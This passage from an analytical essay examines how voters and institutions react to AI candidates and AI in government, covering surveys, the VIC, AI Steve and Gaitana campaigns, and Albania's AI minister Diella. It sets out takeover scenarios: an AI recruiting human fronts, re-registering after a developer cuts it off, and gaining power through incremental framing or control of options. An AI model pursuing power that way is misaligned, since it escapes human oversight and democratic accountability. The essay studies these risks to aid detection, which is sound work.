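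A larger experiment six years later gave similar results with a more local issue. Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis?*, asked 1,205 Germans about choosing sites for wind turbines. Some read about politicians deciding without AI, and others about politicians deciding with its help. People rated the purely human process slightly higher on input legitimacy. The researchers detected no difference on the other two measures, which suggests that any gap is small but doesn't rule one out.

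That is surprising because another German survey they cite found that only about 15% of people favoured using AI in political decisions. Germans seem to object far more to the general idea than to a particular use of it. If so, a government could introduce AI into one wind farm decision after another without much protest, even though most voters would reject the whole programme if asked to approve it all at once.

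Lünich and colleagues also tested whether a crisis makes people more willing to rely on AI. Some participants read about energy as a matter of national security, following Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. This framing had no significant effect on how people rated the AI's involvement compared with politicians alone. Waiting for an emergency to ask for power might therefore help an AI less than expected, though reading about a crisis is much milder than living through one.

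For *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Haesevoets and colleagues ran three studies of people in the UK. Participants wanted AI to have considerably less weight in public decisions than politicians, citizens or human experts, and to advise rather than decide by itself. They thought AI, like human experts, would mostly improve the results of decisions. They also found it more suitable for decisions with little ideological content. People would therefore resist an AI less if it asked to schedule road repairs than if it asked to set the rate of income tax. Surveys of the UK and Japan in *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* likewise found people open to MPs using AI as a tool but deeply resistant to letting it make democratic decisions.

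In the Rutgers and Global Dialogues figures, support falls as the AI takes over more of the work. The figures come from different questions, so only the general direction is worth comparing.

| What the AI does | People who accept or choose it | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the issues while people decide | 49.7% | Global Dialogues, round 9 |
| Assists with hiring | 34% | Rutgers, US |
| Represents a person's arguments | 26.6% | Global Dialogues, round 9 |
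| Assists with parole decisions | 26% | Rutgers, US |
| Attends a meeting in a person's place | 9.5% | Global Dialogues, round 9 |
| Makes the final call on hiring, loans or parole | Under 10% | Rutgers, US |
| Decides community matters on people's behalf | 3.7% | Global Dialogues, round 9 |

Better performance might do little to change this. The ninth Global Dialogue asked people to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans. Even so, 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. One widely shared reason was that "we humans are the ones affected". An AI could not answer this objection by getting more decisions right, because the objection is to who holds power.

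*Artificial Intelligence in deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) describes an "AI penalty" in public discussion as well, so people are sometimes suspicious of AI advice too. But they accept advice from an AI much more readily than they accept its authority. In the EU budget experiment, the politicians in the mixed arrangement chose from an AI's suggestions, and people thought this procedure was as fair as one without AI. That acceptance is a concern because whoever writes the list of options has a good deal of power over the outcome, particularly if the politicians have neither the time nor the staff to look for others.

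The same problem would arise if a person stood for office and promised to follow an AI's decisions. Formally, the person would be in charge and the AI would only advise. These studies suggest that voters judge such arrangements by whether a person makes the final decision. Voters who apply that test could accept an official who never disagrees with the AI. Pollsters would do better to ask how often the official would have to overrule the AI for the arrangement to be acceptable.

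### Could the AI change people's minds?

Opinions about an AI candidate would change during a campaign, especially if the AI could talk to every voter individually. Two large studies published in December 2025 measured how much chatbots can change political opinions.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues had people talk to a model that argued for one of the two main candidates in a real election. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, which is more than political adverts usually achieve. In Canada and Poland, the models moved opposing voters by about 10 points. The models relied mostly on facts and evidence, although some of their claims were wrong.

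*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg and colleagues) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. Further training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. Tailoring the message to each person mattered much less. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Companies have since released far more capable models, but in the study a model's size mattered less than how developers trained and instructed it. A moderately capable AI might therefore campaign well if somebody had trained it to.

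A shift of 4 points on a scale doesn't mean that 4% of voters change sides, because most people start too far from the middle for a small shift to change their vote. Participants in these studies had also agreed to talk to the chatbot, while real voters can end the chat. The models were arguing for human politicians, so they had nothing obvious to gain. Voters would have good reason to discount an AI's arguments for giving itself power, just as they discount a politician's. The AI might persuade more voters by letting other chatbots or its human supporters make the case.

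Talking to an AI can also harden opinions. Across the 2025 Global Dialogues, 44.5% of people said they felt more certain of their beliefs after interacting with AI, and only 4.8% felt less certain. If that is accurate, months of talking to an AI candidate could leave its supporters more devoted without converting many opponents. *Democracy and AI* mentions a study with the UK's AI Security Institute in which talking to an AI increased people's political knowledge about as much as searching the internet. Voters might therefore learn about politics from an AI candidate without learning much about the candidate itself.

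### What a hypothetical question leaves out

In each of these polls, respondents had to imagine people giving power to an AI that had not requested it, rather than an AI openly seeking power. Some people who like the idea of a neutral machine in parliament might change their minds if they learned it had put itself forward, while others might see that as a sign of initiative.

The hypothetical AI in these polls also has no owner, record or opponent. A real candidate would run on a particular company's model, and its rivals would make sure voters knew which one and would use the model's past mistakes in their adverts. But a real candidate could also answer letters at any hour and might turn out to be funny, which a poll question can't convey.

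An AI's chances would also depend on the voting system. With 41% of the vote, it would lose to a single human opponent who won everyone else's support. In a race where the candidate with the most votes wins, it could beat two human candidates with 35% if they split the rest nearly evenly. Even if most people would refuse an AI, they might therefore need to agree on a human candidate to defeat it.

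The polls on worry also don't measure what people would give up to reduce it. Support for restrictions on AI could be as weak as the support for democracy that Graham and Svolik tested. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September 2026 survey of 2,051 US adults. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but very few wanted to stop AI completely, partly because most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. A voter who worries about AI harming people but also wants to stay ahead of China could respond to an alarming AI candidate by demanding either stricter rules or an American AI candidate.

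Respondents also answer alone, whereas during a campaign they would know what their friends and party leaders thought, and many would adjust. Someone who privately likes the AI might keep quiet until it reaches 20% in the polls and supporting it stops being embarrassing. Opponents might likewise say little until a well-known politician calls for limits on AI development.

Researchers could simulate an open bid more closely than they have so far by describing the same AI candidate to two groups, telling one that a person had launched the campaign and the other that the AI had started it unprompted. They could ask both groups about voting intentions and limits on training new models, to see whether any alarm extended beyond the candidate. If support were around 40%, they would need about 1,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference. Rasmussen interviewed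 almost 1,500 people in three days. Respondents would still face no consequences for saying yes to the AI.

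## AI candidates in elections since 2018

Several people have run for office, or tried to, while promising to let an AI make or shape their decisions. Voters could choose an AI's human stand-in over ordinary politicians, and election officials and AI companies had to decide whether to allow these bids.

### Early candidates

In April 2018, Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama, a city in western Tokyo, using posters that showed a female-looking robot. He said AI would study residents' petitions and the city's budget and judge proposals without favouritism. Matsuda won about 4,000 votes, roughly 9% of the total, and came third. No AI at the time could have run a city or even discussed one competently, so people were voting on the idea of using AI in government.

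An artists' collective helped found Denmark's Synthetic Party in 2022, with a chatbot called Leader Lars as its figurehead. The chatbot drew its policies from the writings of small Danish parties, and the founders hoped to represent the roughly 20% of Danes who don't vote. One policy was a basic income of 100,000 kroner a month, more than double the average wage. The party fell far short of the about 20,000 signatures it needed to get on the ballot that year.

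Steve Endacott, a British businessman, stood for Parliament in Brighton in July 2024 as the human representative of AI Steve, a voice chatbot made by his company. Popular Science's *AI candidates are running for office* reports that the chatbot could hold up to 10,000 conversations at once, and that Endacott planned to use summaries of them to decide which policies to push for. He promised to vote in line with AI Steve's policies even when he disagreed. *Mayor AI?* (Kelly, 2024) describes a second chatbot on his website that ran a search and suggested a new policy whenever a voter asked about something AI Steve had no position on. Endacott got 179 votes, about 0.3%, but the campaign was good advertising for his company, which sells voice chatbots.

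Popular Science also lists a Belarusian chatbot, Yas Gaspadar. Opposition figures in exile presented it as a candidate in early 2024, joking that nobody could arrest it. The government had closed the upcoming parliamentary election to its real opponents.

These campaigns had little in common apart from the AI. Endacott had a product to sell, the Danes were making art, and the Belarusians were protesting against a dictatorship.

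### VIC in Cheyenne

Victor Miller's mayoral campaign in Wyoming began after city officials refused his anonymous request for public records. He thought a chatbot would have known the law and released them. So he built VIC, short for Virtual Integrated Citizen, on OpenAI's GPT-4 and offered to be its "meat avatar", signing papers and attending meetings while it made every decision. In *The rise and fall of America's AI mayoral candidate*, Thier (2024) asked Miller why he didn't run himself, since VIC's ideals were so close to his own, and Miller answered that he was part of the problem too.

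Wyoming's Secretary of State, Chuck Gray, asked Cheyenne's city clerk to reject the application. In a letter quoted in Quartz's *Vote for me and I'll let AI call the shots*, he said the application violated both the letter and the spirit of the election code. Gray argued that a candidate must be a "qualified elector", which means a real person. He added that even if "VIC" was only a false name for a real person, candidates had to use the full name they were known by. Miller replied that he was the candidate and that Vic was short for Victor.

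In Wyoming the city clerk, not the Secretary of State, certifies candidates for city office. The clerk kept Miller on the ballot, but the chatbot's name was removed. In July the county clerk, Debra Lee, announced that VIC could not run because it was not a registered voter. She added that Miller had always described VIC as separate from him.

This settled whose name voters would see, but anyone who wanted VIC to run the city could still vote for Miller. A law could forbid mayors to hand over decisions to a chatbot, but it would be hard to enforce against a mayor who signed every document personally and didn't say where the decisions came from.

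In June, OpenAI closed the public version of VIC and cut off Endacott's chatbot. The company told Kelly that both had broken its rules against political campaigning. Miller said VIC still worked on his own account, and he planned to take it to a local library with a microphone so that voters could question it. He then built a second version on the same OpenAI service, and according to Thier it worked identically. He had threatened to move to Llama 3, a Meta model that Meta can't switch off because anyone can download it.

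A developer may be unable to end an early bid by withdrawing the model, though people who expect such a bid to be harmless often assume it could. OpenAI tried this in Cheyenne, and Miller, a library worker, got around it within weeks. OpenAI presumably didn't try very hard because the stakes were so low, and it would have far more reason to keep trying to block a system that had launched its own campaign. But an AI that can write software should find it at least as easy as Miller did to set itself up again under another account.

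OpenAI's control over VIC created a different problem. InsideHook's *An AI Chatbot Is Running for Mayor* reports that after an update, VIC's voice changed from a masculine cowboy's to a cheerful woman's, and VIC began spelling out its name letter by letter. Miller blamed OpenAI. A company that can accidentally change a mayor's voice could also change the mayor's positions on taxes, on purpose or not. Miller wanted to free Cheyenne from fallible officials, but he would have made the city dependent on OpenAI, a San Francisco company that had already tried to shut VIC down.

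Miller came fourth in the mayoral election on 20 August, with 327 of 11,036 votes (3%). The incumbent, Patrick Collins, received 6,286. Gray concluded that the AI message had not resonated. Miller was heartened, because he has only a handful of friends and relatives and most of his voters must have been strangers. The figures can't really show whether the AI message won him votes, since unknown candidates without a party usually do badly, and Miller might have done worse without VIC, which got him into the national press.

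Gray called the candidacy "unprecedented and very disturbing", and no one else in office came much closer to alarm, but he asked only for one application to be rejected. OpenAI's complaint was about campaigning and would have applied equally to a chatbot that wrote leaflets for a human mayor. Neither response concerned how companies develop AI.

Miller's next plan may matter more than his election result. He announced a Rational Governance Alliance, which would design a way for AI to take full responsibility for an office while people act as "the legal and physical intermediaries". If the alliance attracts members, an AI that wanted humans to act on its behalf could find willing people among them.

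### Gaitana in Colombia

Gaitana, a blue-skinned avatar in feathered clothes, campaigned in Colombia's legislative elections of 8 March 2026. It is named after a 16th-century Indigenous woman who led a rebellion against the Spanish. Carlos Redondo, an engineer from the Zenú people, originally built the platform behind it so that young people in his community could vote online on how to spend local budgets. El Español's *Gaitana, la candidata indígena a las elecciones legislativas de Colombia* (2026) says the team grew from 20 people to about 95.

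Redondo's group originally wanted to register a movement made up entirely of AI. The National Electoral Council refused twice, according to BLU Radio's *¿Qué hay detrás de la primera candidatura al Congreso*, and El Español reports that it did so because the proposal was unconstitutional. The council later approved a hybrid, with Redondo standing for the Senate and Alba Luz Rincón, a sociologist from the Embera-Katío people, for the lower house. The letters "IA", Spanish for AI, appeared in blue on the ballot. The national registry, which organises elections, told the news agency AFP that this was legally a human candidate campaigning through an AI platform, according to El Dínamo's *Una candidata creada con IA en Colombia busca un escaño indígena* (2026).

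If either of them had won, an operator would have uploaded each bill to the platform. The AI would have turned it into infographics and sent them to users, who would have voted yes or no. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Gaitana, a Blue AI Bot, Enters Colombia’s Parliamentary Race* says the majority would have decided how the legislator voted. The platform would have recorded the results on Ethereum, a public database best known for cryptocurrency, so that anyone could check them. Users could also propose laws.

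Gaitana would have had much less authority than VIC, because Redondo offered to obey the people who used the chatbot, while Miller offered to obey the chatbot itself. A co-founder, Natalia Aase, told The Bogotá Post that humans led the project and that many outlets had wrongly reported an AI going to Congress. She also argued that the system resisted corruption because at least 100 people had to approve a decision, and nobody can manipulate a hundred strangers. That is a good argument as far as bribery goes, but it doesn't rule out manipulation by the AI, because all hundred would be reading its summary of the bill and most would probably never open the original.

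The campaign had encouraged the misunderstanding that Aase complained about. When BLU Radio asked Redondo whether voters might feel deceived, he said the campaign had begun with a "mystery" phase, which had helped its videos spread, and that explanations would follow. Some had more than a million views. This seems fairly normal for political marketing, but a large audience also learned from it that a candidate who claims to be an AI probably has an engineer behind it.

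Gaitana IA attracted less interest from voters than from viewers. The Bogotá Post reports that it received fewer than 3,000 votes in total, less than 2% of those cast for the Indigenous seats. Colombia reserves two Senate seats and one lower-house seat for Indigenous peoples, though any citizen may vote for them. El País's *Gaitana IA, la candidatura hecha con inteligencia artificial para ganar una curul* (2026) counts 20 options in the Senate contest and 15 in the lower-house contest. If voters had chosen at random among 20 options, each would have received about 5%. Two established Indigenous parties, MAIS and AICO, won the Senate seats, according to Colombia One's *Latest Legislative Vote Update Confirms Polarization and Fragmentation in Colombia*.

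The platform had more than 10,000 registered users before the election. Even if all of Gaitana's votes came from these users, fewer than a third of them voted for it. Some were probably too young to vote, since the developers were as young as 14, and others may have lived abroad. But signing up to talk to an AI also takes much less commitment than voting for it.

In La República's *Podemos llegar al mundo* (2026), Redondo said Gaitana had started first in voting intentions and finished fourth. He blamed traditional politicians' fear of a tool that could watch them, and opponents' scare stories about religion and AI's water use. He also admitted that mostly middle- and upper-income people had used the tool, although the project was meant to give poor rural communities a voice. Lozada and Chandran, in *An AI avatar is running to represent Indigenous voters in Colombia*, had noted concerns about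 access and bias before the vote.

These objections were about God, water and who really speaks for Indigenous Colombians. None was that an AI might take power and keep it. If an AI ever made its own bid for power, its opponents would probably use whichever complaints worked best locally, and they might rarely mention the danger that AI researchers have in mind.

### How much did the AI do?

Each of these campaigns was a person's idea, and that person could have stopped it at any time. The AI's contribution ranged from answering questions to summarising other people's opinions.

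| Campaign | Who started it | What the AI would do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matsuda, Tama, 2018 | Matsuda | Analyse petitions and budgets | About 9%, third place |
| Synthetic Party, Denmark, 2022 | Artists | Supply the party's policies | Not on the ballot |
| AI Steve, Brighton, 2024 | Endacott | Turn voters' conversations into policies | 0.3% |
| VIC, Cheyenne, 2024 | Miller | Make every decision | 3%, fourth place |
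| Gaitana, Colombia, 2026 | Redondo and young Zenú people | Summarise bills and find a consensus | Under 2%, no seat |
| StarkFreedom, US, 2026 | Aaron Day | Research, polling, legal drafting and adverts | Sought no office |

News reports in September described StarkFreedom, a super PAC (an independent campaign fund), as run by AI. Day, a political activist in New Hampshire, launched it to punish the Republican Party. Griffiths explains that it planned to spend up to $2.5 million on minor candidates in four close Senate races, hoping they would draw more votes than the gap between the two main parties and so tip the seats to the Democrats. The first candidate was Edmond Laplante of the Constitution Party, who was polling at 2%. Day chose the target and the method, and AI was to do most of the office work.

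A human strategist with AI staff could easily have more effect on who governs than any of the AI candidates did. A fund like this can work without anyone voting for an AI, and voters who saw Laplante's adverts would have had little reason to think about AI.

Claude2028, the joke campaign for the US presidency, is the only case in which the AI candidate did most of the campaigning itself. VIC generally spoke only when Miller held up a microphone.

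### What the votes can tell us

The results seem to count against the idea that frustrated voters are ready for AI rule. In the Heartland Institute's poll, 41% of young US voters said they would let an AI control most policy, but in Cheyenne 3% of voters of all ages voted for it. The results don't suggest growing acceptance either, since the best one came in 2018, when the technology was worst, though the elections were too different to show much about change over time. Tama had only three candidates, for example, and Matsuda promised far less than Miller.

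Endacott and Redondo both lost badly, even though each offered an AI that helps people decide, which respondents in the Global Dialogues much preferred to one that decides for them. Perhaps voters liked the idea but not enough to give up their usual party, or perhaps they didn't believe that an unknown candidate with a chatbot could deliver it.

All these candidates were also certain to lose, and most of them knew it. Miller said before the vote that he didn't expect to win. Voters can support a hopeless candidate as a joke, and officials can tolerate one. Nobody knows how people in Cheyenne would have reacted if VIC had been polling at 35% a week before the election. Local businesses and the other candidates would have had a reason to ask what the chatbot would do in office, who could alter it and how to remove it, and some of its 327 voters might have reconsidered.

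The AI systems were also weak. An AI that can mispronounce its own name isn't frightening, so calm reactions to it are little evidence of how people would respond to one that could outargue every rival. Voters might stay calm anyway if they saw the stronger system as just another AI candidate like the one in Cheyenne. They might just as easily become alarmed during its first televised debate.

### Why every AI candidate comes with a person

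Wyoming and Colombia limit candidacy to human beings, and the US Constitution requires a president to be a natural-born citizen who is at least 35. Unless lawmakers grant AI systems legal personhood, an AI seeking elected office will need a person to run on its behalf.

These rules, meant to keep AIs out of office, are sensible, but they would also make it harder to tell whether an AI or a person started a campaign. Suppose an AI decided by itself to run for mayor of Cheyenne. It would have to recruit a resident to file the papers and promise to follow its decisions. On the ballot and in the local paper, this would look just like Miller's campaign.

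Miller and Redondo were easy to investigate because they told every reporter who asked that the idea was theirs. A candidate recruited by an AI might say the same, either at the AI's suggestion or out of vanity. Albania's AI minister, Diella, took office without a human candidate because the prime minister appointed it.

### How stunts weaken the signal

AI campaigns started by people make a real bid by an AI harder to recognise. A rough calculation with invented numbers illustrates the effect. In it, "stunt" means any apparent AI bid that a person started, including sincere ones like Redondo's.

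Suppose that a dangerous AI, if one exists, has a 0.3 probability of bidding openly in a given year. Suppose also that stunts occur in a share *q* of years, whether or not such an AI exists. Without a dangerous AI, the public sees an apparent bid with probability *q*. With one, the public sees at least one apparent bid unless the AI stays quiet and there is no stunt either. That probability is 1 − 0.7(1 − *q*), or 0.3 + 0.7*q*. An apparent bid is therefore more likely when a dangerous AI exists by a factor of

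(0.3 + 0.7*q*) / *q*.

If stunts occur in 2% of years, the factor is 0.314/0.02, or about 16. If they occur in 25% of years, it is 0.475/0.25, or 1.9. The last column below shows the probability a voter should assign to a dangerous AI existing after seeing an apparent bid, if they assigned it 10% before.

| Years with a stunt | How many times likelier an apparent bid is if a dangerous AI exists | Belief after seeing one |
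|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15.7 | 64% |
| 10% | 3.7 | 29% |
| 25% | 1.9 | 17% |
| 44% | 1.4 | 13% |

The bottom row is closest to the record. Matsuda, the Synthetic Party, Miller, Endacott, Gaitana and Claude2028 fall in four of the nine years from 2018 to 2026 (44%). Given these numbers, someone who hears only that "an AI is running for office" should hardly react. Stunts also take less work than they used to. Redondo had a team of dozens, while Claude2028 had a website within an hour of a joke.

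A year with no apparent bid is 0.7 times as likely if a dangerous AI exists as if none does, whatever *q* is, so it should lower the voter's estimate from 10% to about 7%. Stunts don't change this, but the more of them there are, the rarer such years become. Capable AIs may also prefer to wait or to work behind the scenes, which would make a quiet year less reassuring.

The calculation treats all apparent bids alike, but people can improve on it by investigating who started each one. Suppose stunts occur in 25% of years, and investigators can show that a person started 90% of them, without ever blaming a person for a bid that an AI started. Unexplained stunts then occur in only 2.5% of years. An unexplained bid is about 13 times as likely if a dangerous AI exists as if none does, so it should raise the voter's estimate that one exists from 10% to about 59%, restoring most of the evidential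 value lost to stunts.

Investigation works less well if the AI recruits a person who can convincingly claim the bid as their own. If investigators wrongly attribute half of the AI's real bids to the people fronting them, the factor falls to about 7 and the voter's estimate ends at 43%, which is still far better than the 17% without any investigation.

Election offices could routinely require anyone who promises to follow an AI's decisions to name the model, say who first proposed the campaign, and keep the conversations in which it began. They could start while these candidates are still mostly librarians and engineers. Miller would probably have handed over his conversations willingly, since he went into politics to complain about an office that wouldn't release its records.

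## Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that his new cabinet would include an AI system called Diella. Diella had launched eight months earlier as a help feature on a government website. That makes it the closest thing so far to a real test of incremental framing, in which a large transfer of authority happens through a series of small, useful steps.

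### From help desk to cabinet

Diella, whose name means "sun", went online in January 2025 on e-Albania, the site where Albanians apply for official documents. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026). Diella appeared as a smiling woman in traditional dress, with the face and voice of the actor Anila Bisha. People had little reason to object to a chatbot that saved them a trip to a government office. By September, Diella had handled 972,000 interactions, and 36,000 documents carried its digital seal, according to government figures in *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim* (Java News).

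Newsit's *Αγωγή στον Ράμα κάνει η ηθοποιός πίσω από την ψηφιακή «υπουργό»* (2026) reports that Rama floated the idea of an AI minister, or even an AI prime minister, in August. On 11 September he presented Diella as the minister for public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. Diella would manage and award all public tenders, according to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, and Rama promised that this would rid them completely of corruption.

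Rama had picked a good job for an AI. Corrupt tenders are a familiar scandal in Albania and an obstacle to joining the European Union, which the government hopes to do by 2030. In a later interview, quoted in Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026), he argued that Albania is "a country of cousins", while technology has no friends, doesn't accept coffee and doesn't fear reprisals. Comparing bids also involves little ideology, and the British participants in Haesevoets and colleagues' studies found AI more suitable for such decisions.

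### What the law gave it

Diella received almost no legal authority. The 16-member cabinet that President Bajram Begaj approved on 15 September did not include it. Rama was instead given "responsibility for the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister", according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). Albania's constitution requires every minister to be a natural person, so Diella couldn't vote in cabinet or take responsibility for a decision, and Rama would answer for whatever it did.

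The AI minister doesn't seem to have made any decisions. A month after the announcement, the avatar was still giving e-Albania users simple answers, and DW found no evidence that it had a real role in decisions. The government had not disclosed what data the avatar relied on or who supervised it. In February 2026, Besmir Semanaj, an IT specialist, still knew of no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker (Shehu, 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*).

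| Date | Who described Diella's role | The role |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Rama, presenting his cabinet | Awards all public tenders |
| September 2025 | The president's decrees | A "virtual minister" for which Rama is responsible |
| October 2025 | Semanaj | "Just a chatbot" |
| November 2026 | The Constitutional Court | A tool for processing procurement data faster |
| Late 2026 | The avatar's own script | Helps people get documents and contributes to procurement reform |

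Rama therefore did almost the reverse of incremental framing. Someone who wanted to hand over procurement gradually would have let Diella check paperwork, then rank bids, then recommend winners, and would have avoided the word "minister" for as long as possible. Rama started with the title and an enormous promise, then handed over almost no power. Albanians could react mainly to the idea of an AI holding power, because Diella held very little.

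A year later, he described the project far more modestly. In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 25 September 2026, he said that he had not meant to transfer sovereignty from people to machines, and that no machine carries democratic legitimacy (Zëri, *Rama*, 2026). In Grillo and Prato's model, such a retreat could help a leader, since people who had feared an AI awarding every contract might be relieved to hear that it was only a tool. He may also just have been scaling down a promise that the software had never met.

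### Twenty-five minutes in parliament

Diella first appeared in parliament on 18 September 2025, when MPs were due to debate the new government's programme. Rama gave it the floor, and its three-minute speech was shown on two large screens. "I may not be human, but I am constitutional," the avatar said. *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (Semini, 2025) reports its argument that the constitution speaks of duties and accountability and "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood". The avatar added that it had no citizenship, but also no personal ambition.

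Opposition MPs banged on their desks, and the session ended after 25 minutes. They then boycotted the vote, and the programme passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament. Those votes are weak evidence of support for an AI minister, because MPs were voting on the government's whole programme and Rama's Socialists already had a majority.

The protest is hard to interpret too. The right-wing MPs who walked out already disputed the election that produced the parliament. Opposition MPs also believed the government would use Diella to hide corruption, although Semini notes that they didn't explain how. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, thought Rama had deliberately used Diella to distract the opposition, which "found itself debating an avatar" instead of questioning the government's legitimacy.

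Fuga also came closest to objecting to AI power itself. He complained that Albanians were being told they no longer needed parliament to control the government, because "pure intelligence can do it all". The social media users whom Reporter.gr quoted were more weary than frightened. One predicted that even Diella would be corrupt in Albania, and another that the stealing would continue. They didn't seem worried that Diella would harm Albanian politics, though a few posts can't show how common that attitude was.

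### The challenge in court

Thirty-nine MPs from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike the passages about Diella from two presidential decrees. They argued that the president had exceeded his powers because only parliament could create a ministry, and that the governing majority was concentrating power, according to NOA's *Kushtetuesja çon 'Diellën' në seancë plenare* (2025). The case was about Rama and the president, and a win would have removed Diella's title without changing the software.

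The court took up the case on 26 May 2026 and ruled on 8 October, more than a year after the appointment. It never fully examined whether an AI can be a minister, because a majority found that none of its powers allowed it to consider that question. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026) gives the court's statement in full. The court can strike down general rules, but the decrees only gave a task to one person, the prime minister. It can settle disputes between state bodies, but the 39 MPs were not a party to one. It can also check whether an official is eligible for office, but it found that Diella wasn't an official.

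The court's full reasoning followed on 9 November. According to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën"* (2026), Diella was an AI platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently, and nobody had actually appointed it to the cabinet. Diella thus kept its title because it had neither legal status nor an actual cabinet post. If Rama had appointed an ineligible human, there would have been an official whose appointment the court could presumably have examined.

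Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They argued that a minister must be a person who bears political and legal responsibility, and that presenting Diella as one conflicted with the laws on how the government is organized, so it was more than a matter of image. Another judge agreed with the result but worried that ruling on arguments the MPs hadn't raised might make it harder for anyone to bring those arguments later.

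The majority did set some limits. Using AI cannot "create, expand, transfer or replace public powers", according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026). Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) explains that institutions must keep the system under human oversight and be able to suspend it if someone might have tampered with the data, and that the official who holds a power remains responsible for how AI is used in exercising it. On their face, these limits rule out the AI that Rama had announced, which would award tenders by itself. They are probably the most useful result of the affair, and they came from a case brought by an opposition party hostile to the government.

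Oversight can be minimal, though. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official has to approve 20 contracts a week and each attracts eight bids of 100 pages, for a total of 16,000 pages. Someone who reads a page a minute for 40 hours gets through 2,400, or 15%. If an AI ranks the bids, the official will have to trust its ranking for most of the rest. The official's name would be on every contract, as the court requires, but the AI would have picked most of the winners.

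### The actor and the prosecutors

Anila Bisha was watching the cabinet presentation at home with her family when she saw that one of the ministers had her face. She had signed a one-year contract in December 2024 that, by her account, covered only the e-Albania assistant. NOA's *Aktorja Anila Bisha padit Këshillin e Ministrave dhe AKSHI-n për 'Diellën'* (2026) reprints an early television interview in which she said she had taken the news in good humour and received plenty of congratulations.

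Strangers began harassing the actress Anila Bisha online and calling her Diella in the street. Early in 2026 she sued the government, AKSHI, Rama and the company involved, asking for €1 million. A government spokeswoman called the suit absurd but welcomed the chance to resolve the matter in court. On 23 February, a judge refused to suspend the avatar during the case, according to Radio Nacional's *Ankesa për Diellan, Gjykata rrëzon kërkesën e aktores Anila Bisha*. The main case was still open in March.

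Bisha found Diella amusing at first and alarming after a few months, which is a small counterexample to the idea that people get used to things. But she was objecting to the use of her own face, a personal stake that hardly anyone else shares and a problem that a different avatar would solve.

Rama had promised clean tenders, but in December 2025 Albania's special court against corruption ordered measures including house arrest against senior officials at AKSHI, the agency that built and runs Diella. Prosecutors suspected irregularities in tenders for digital infrastructure and services. The agency was still under investigation for alleged bid-rigging in September 2026, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). Meanwhile, the government's website showed Diella in the front row of the cabinet with the deputy prime minister, Belinda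 Balluku, whom prosecutors had charged with interfering in infrastructure tenders, which she denies.

Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls Diella a cover for a scheme to divert public money. That is a much stronger claim than the suspicion that an agency rigged some of its contracts, since an agency could have rigged contracts for years without using an avatar to hide it.

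Even on the milder account, the case exposes a gap in Rama's argument, because the people who run an AI's servers could still favor their cousins, even though the AI has none. They could decide which data it receives and how it scores a bid, and anyone who wanted to fix a tender could approach them instead of the minister. Voters who choose an AI because they distrust officials would still be relying on officials they had probably never heard of.

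### Did Albanians accept it?

Diella's appointment as minister remains in force now that the challenge has been rejected, according to Tv Klan's *Gjykata Kushtetuese publikon vendimin e arsyetuar për ministren virtuale "Diella"* (2026). The latest version lets people ask for a document in ordinary language, then opens the right service and helps them through the forms, as the avatar explains in a video message reported in 24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. The avatar gives a total of over 3 million interactions, about three times the figure from September 2025.

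Monthly use barely changed for most of that time, so this may not show growing acceptance. Before the appointment, the assistant handled about 120,000 interactions a month. If the message dates from November 2026, it handled about 130,000 a month between the appointment and the release of the new version, which then handled 300,000 in its first 17 days. The ministerial title therefore seems to have had little effect on use, while the better software seems to have increased it sharply. Many users may have had no opinion of Diella and simply needed a document such as a birth certificate.

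Much of the public reaction was mockery. Telegrafi's *Bilanci njëvjeçar i Diellës*, a satirical column in the avatar's voice, marks its first year in office. "Diella" complains that protesters projected its face onto the prime minister's office and made it announce its resignation. It admits it has done no work except make speeches, and says the same of its human colleagues. The column's target throughout is Rama's government, which was also the target of most of the serious objections. Bisha said that people who disliked the prime minister now hated her too.

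Albania's AI minister drew a quick reaction, but one closer to a shrug than to the response expected after a warning shot. Parliament was in uproar within a week of the announcement, and a complaint by MPs led the Constitutional Court to set limits on AI in government. This happened even though nobody had been hurt and the system was only a chatbot, which gives some support to people who expect a warning shot. But the uproar didn't lead to a demand for limits on developing AI, and the MPs who went to court praised the project as innovative while attacking the way the president had approved it.

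Diella differs from an AI making an open bid because it did not seek office. Rama appointed it, so Albanians who were angry about it knew whom to blame and could vote against him. An AI that put itself forward would have no such politician behind it, which might make it more frightening or might leave people with nobody to be angry at. It would also lack Rama's 82 votes, and the opposition would have less to gain from attacking it.

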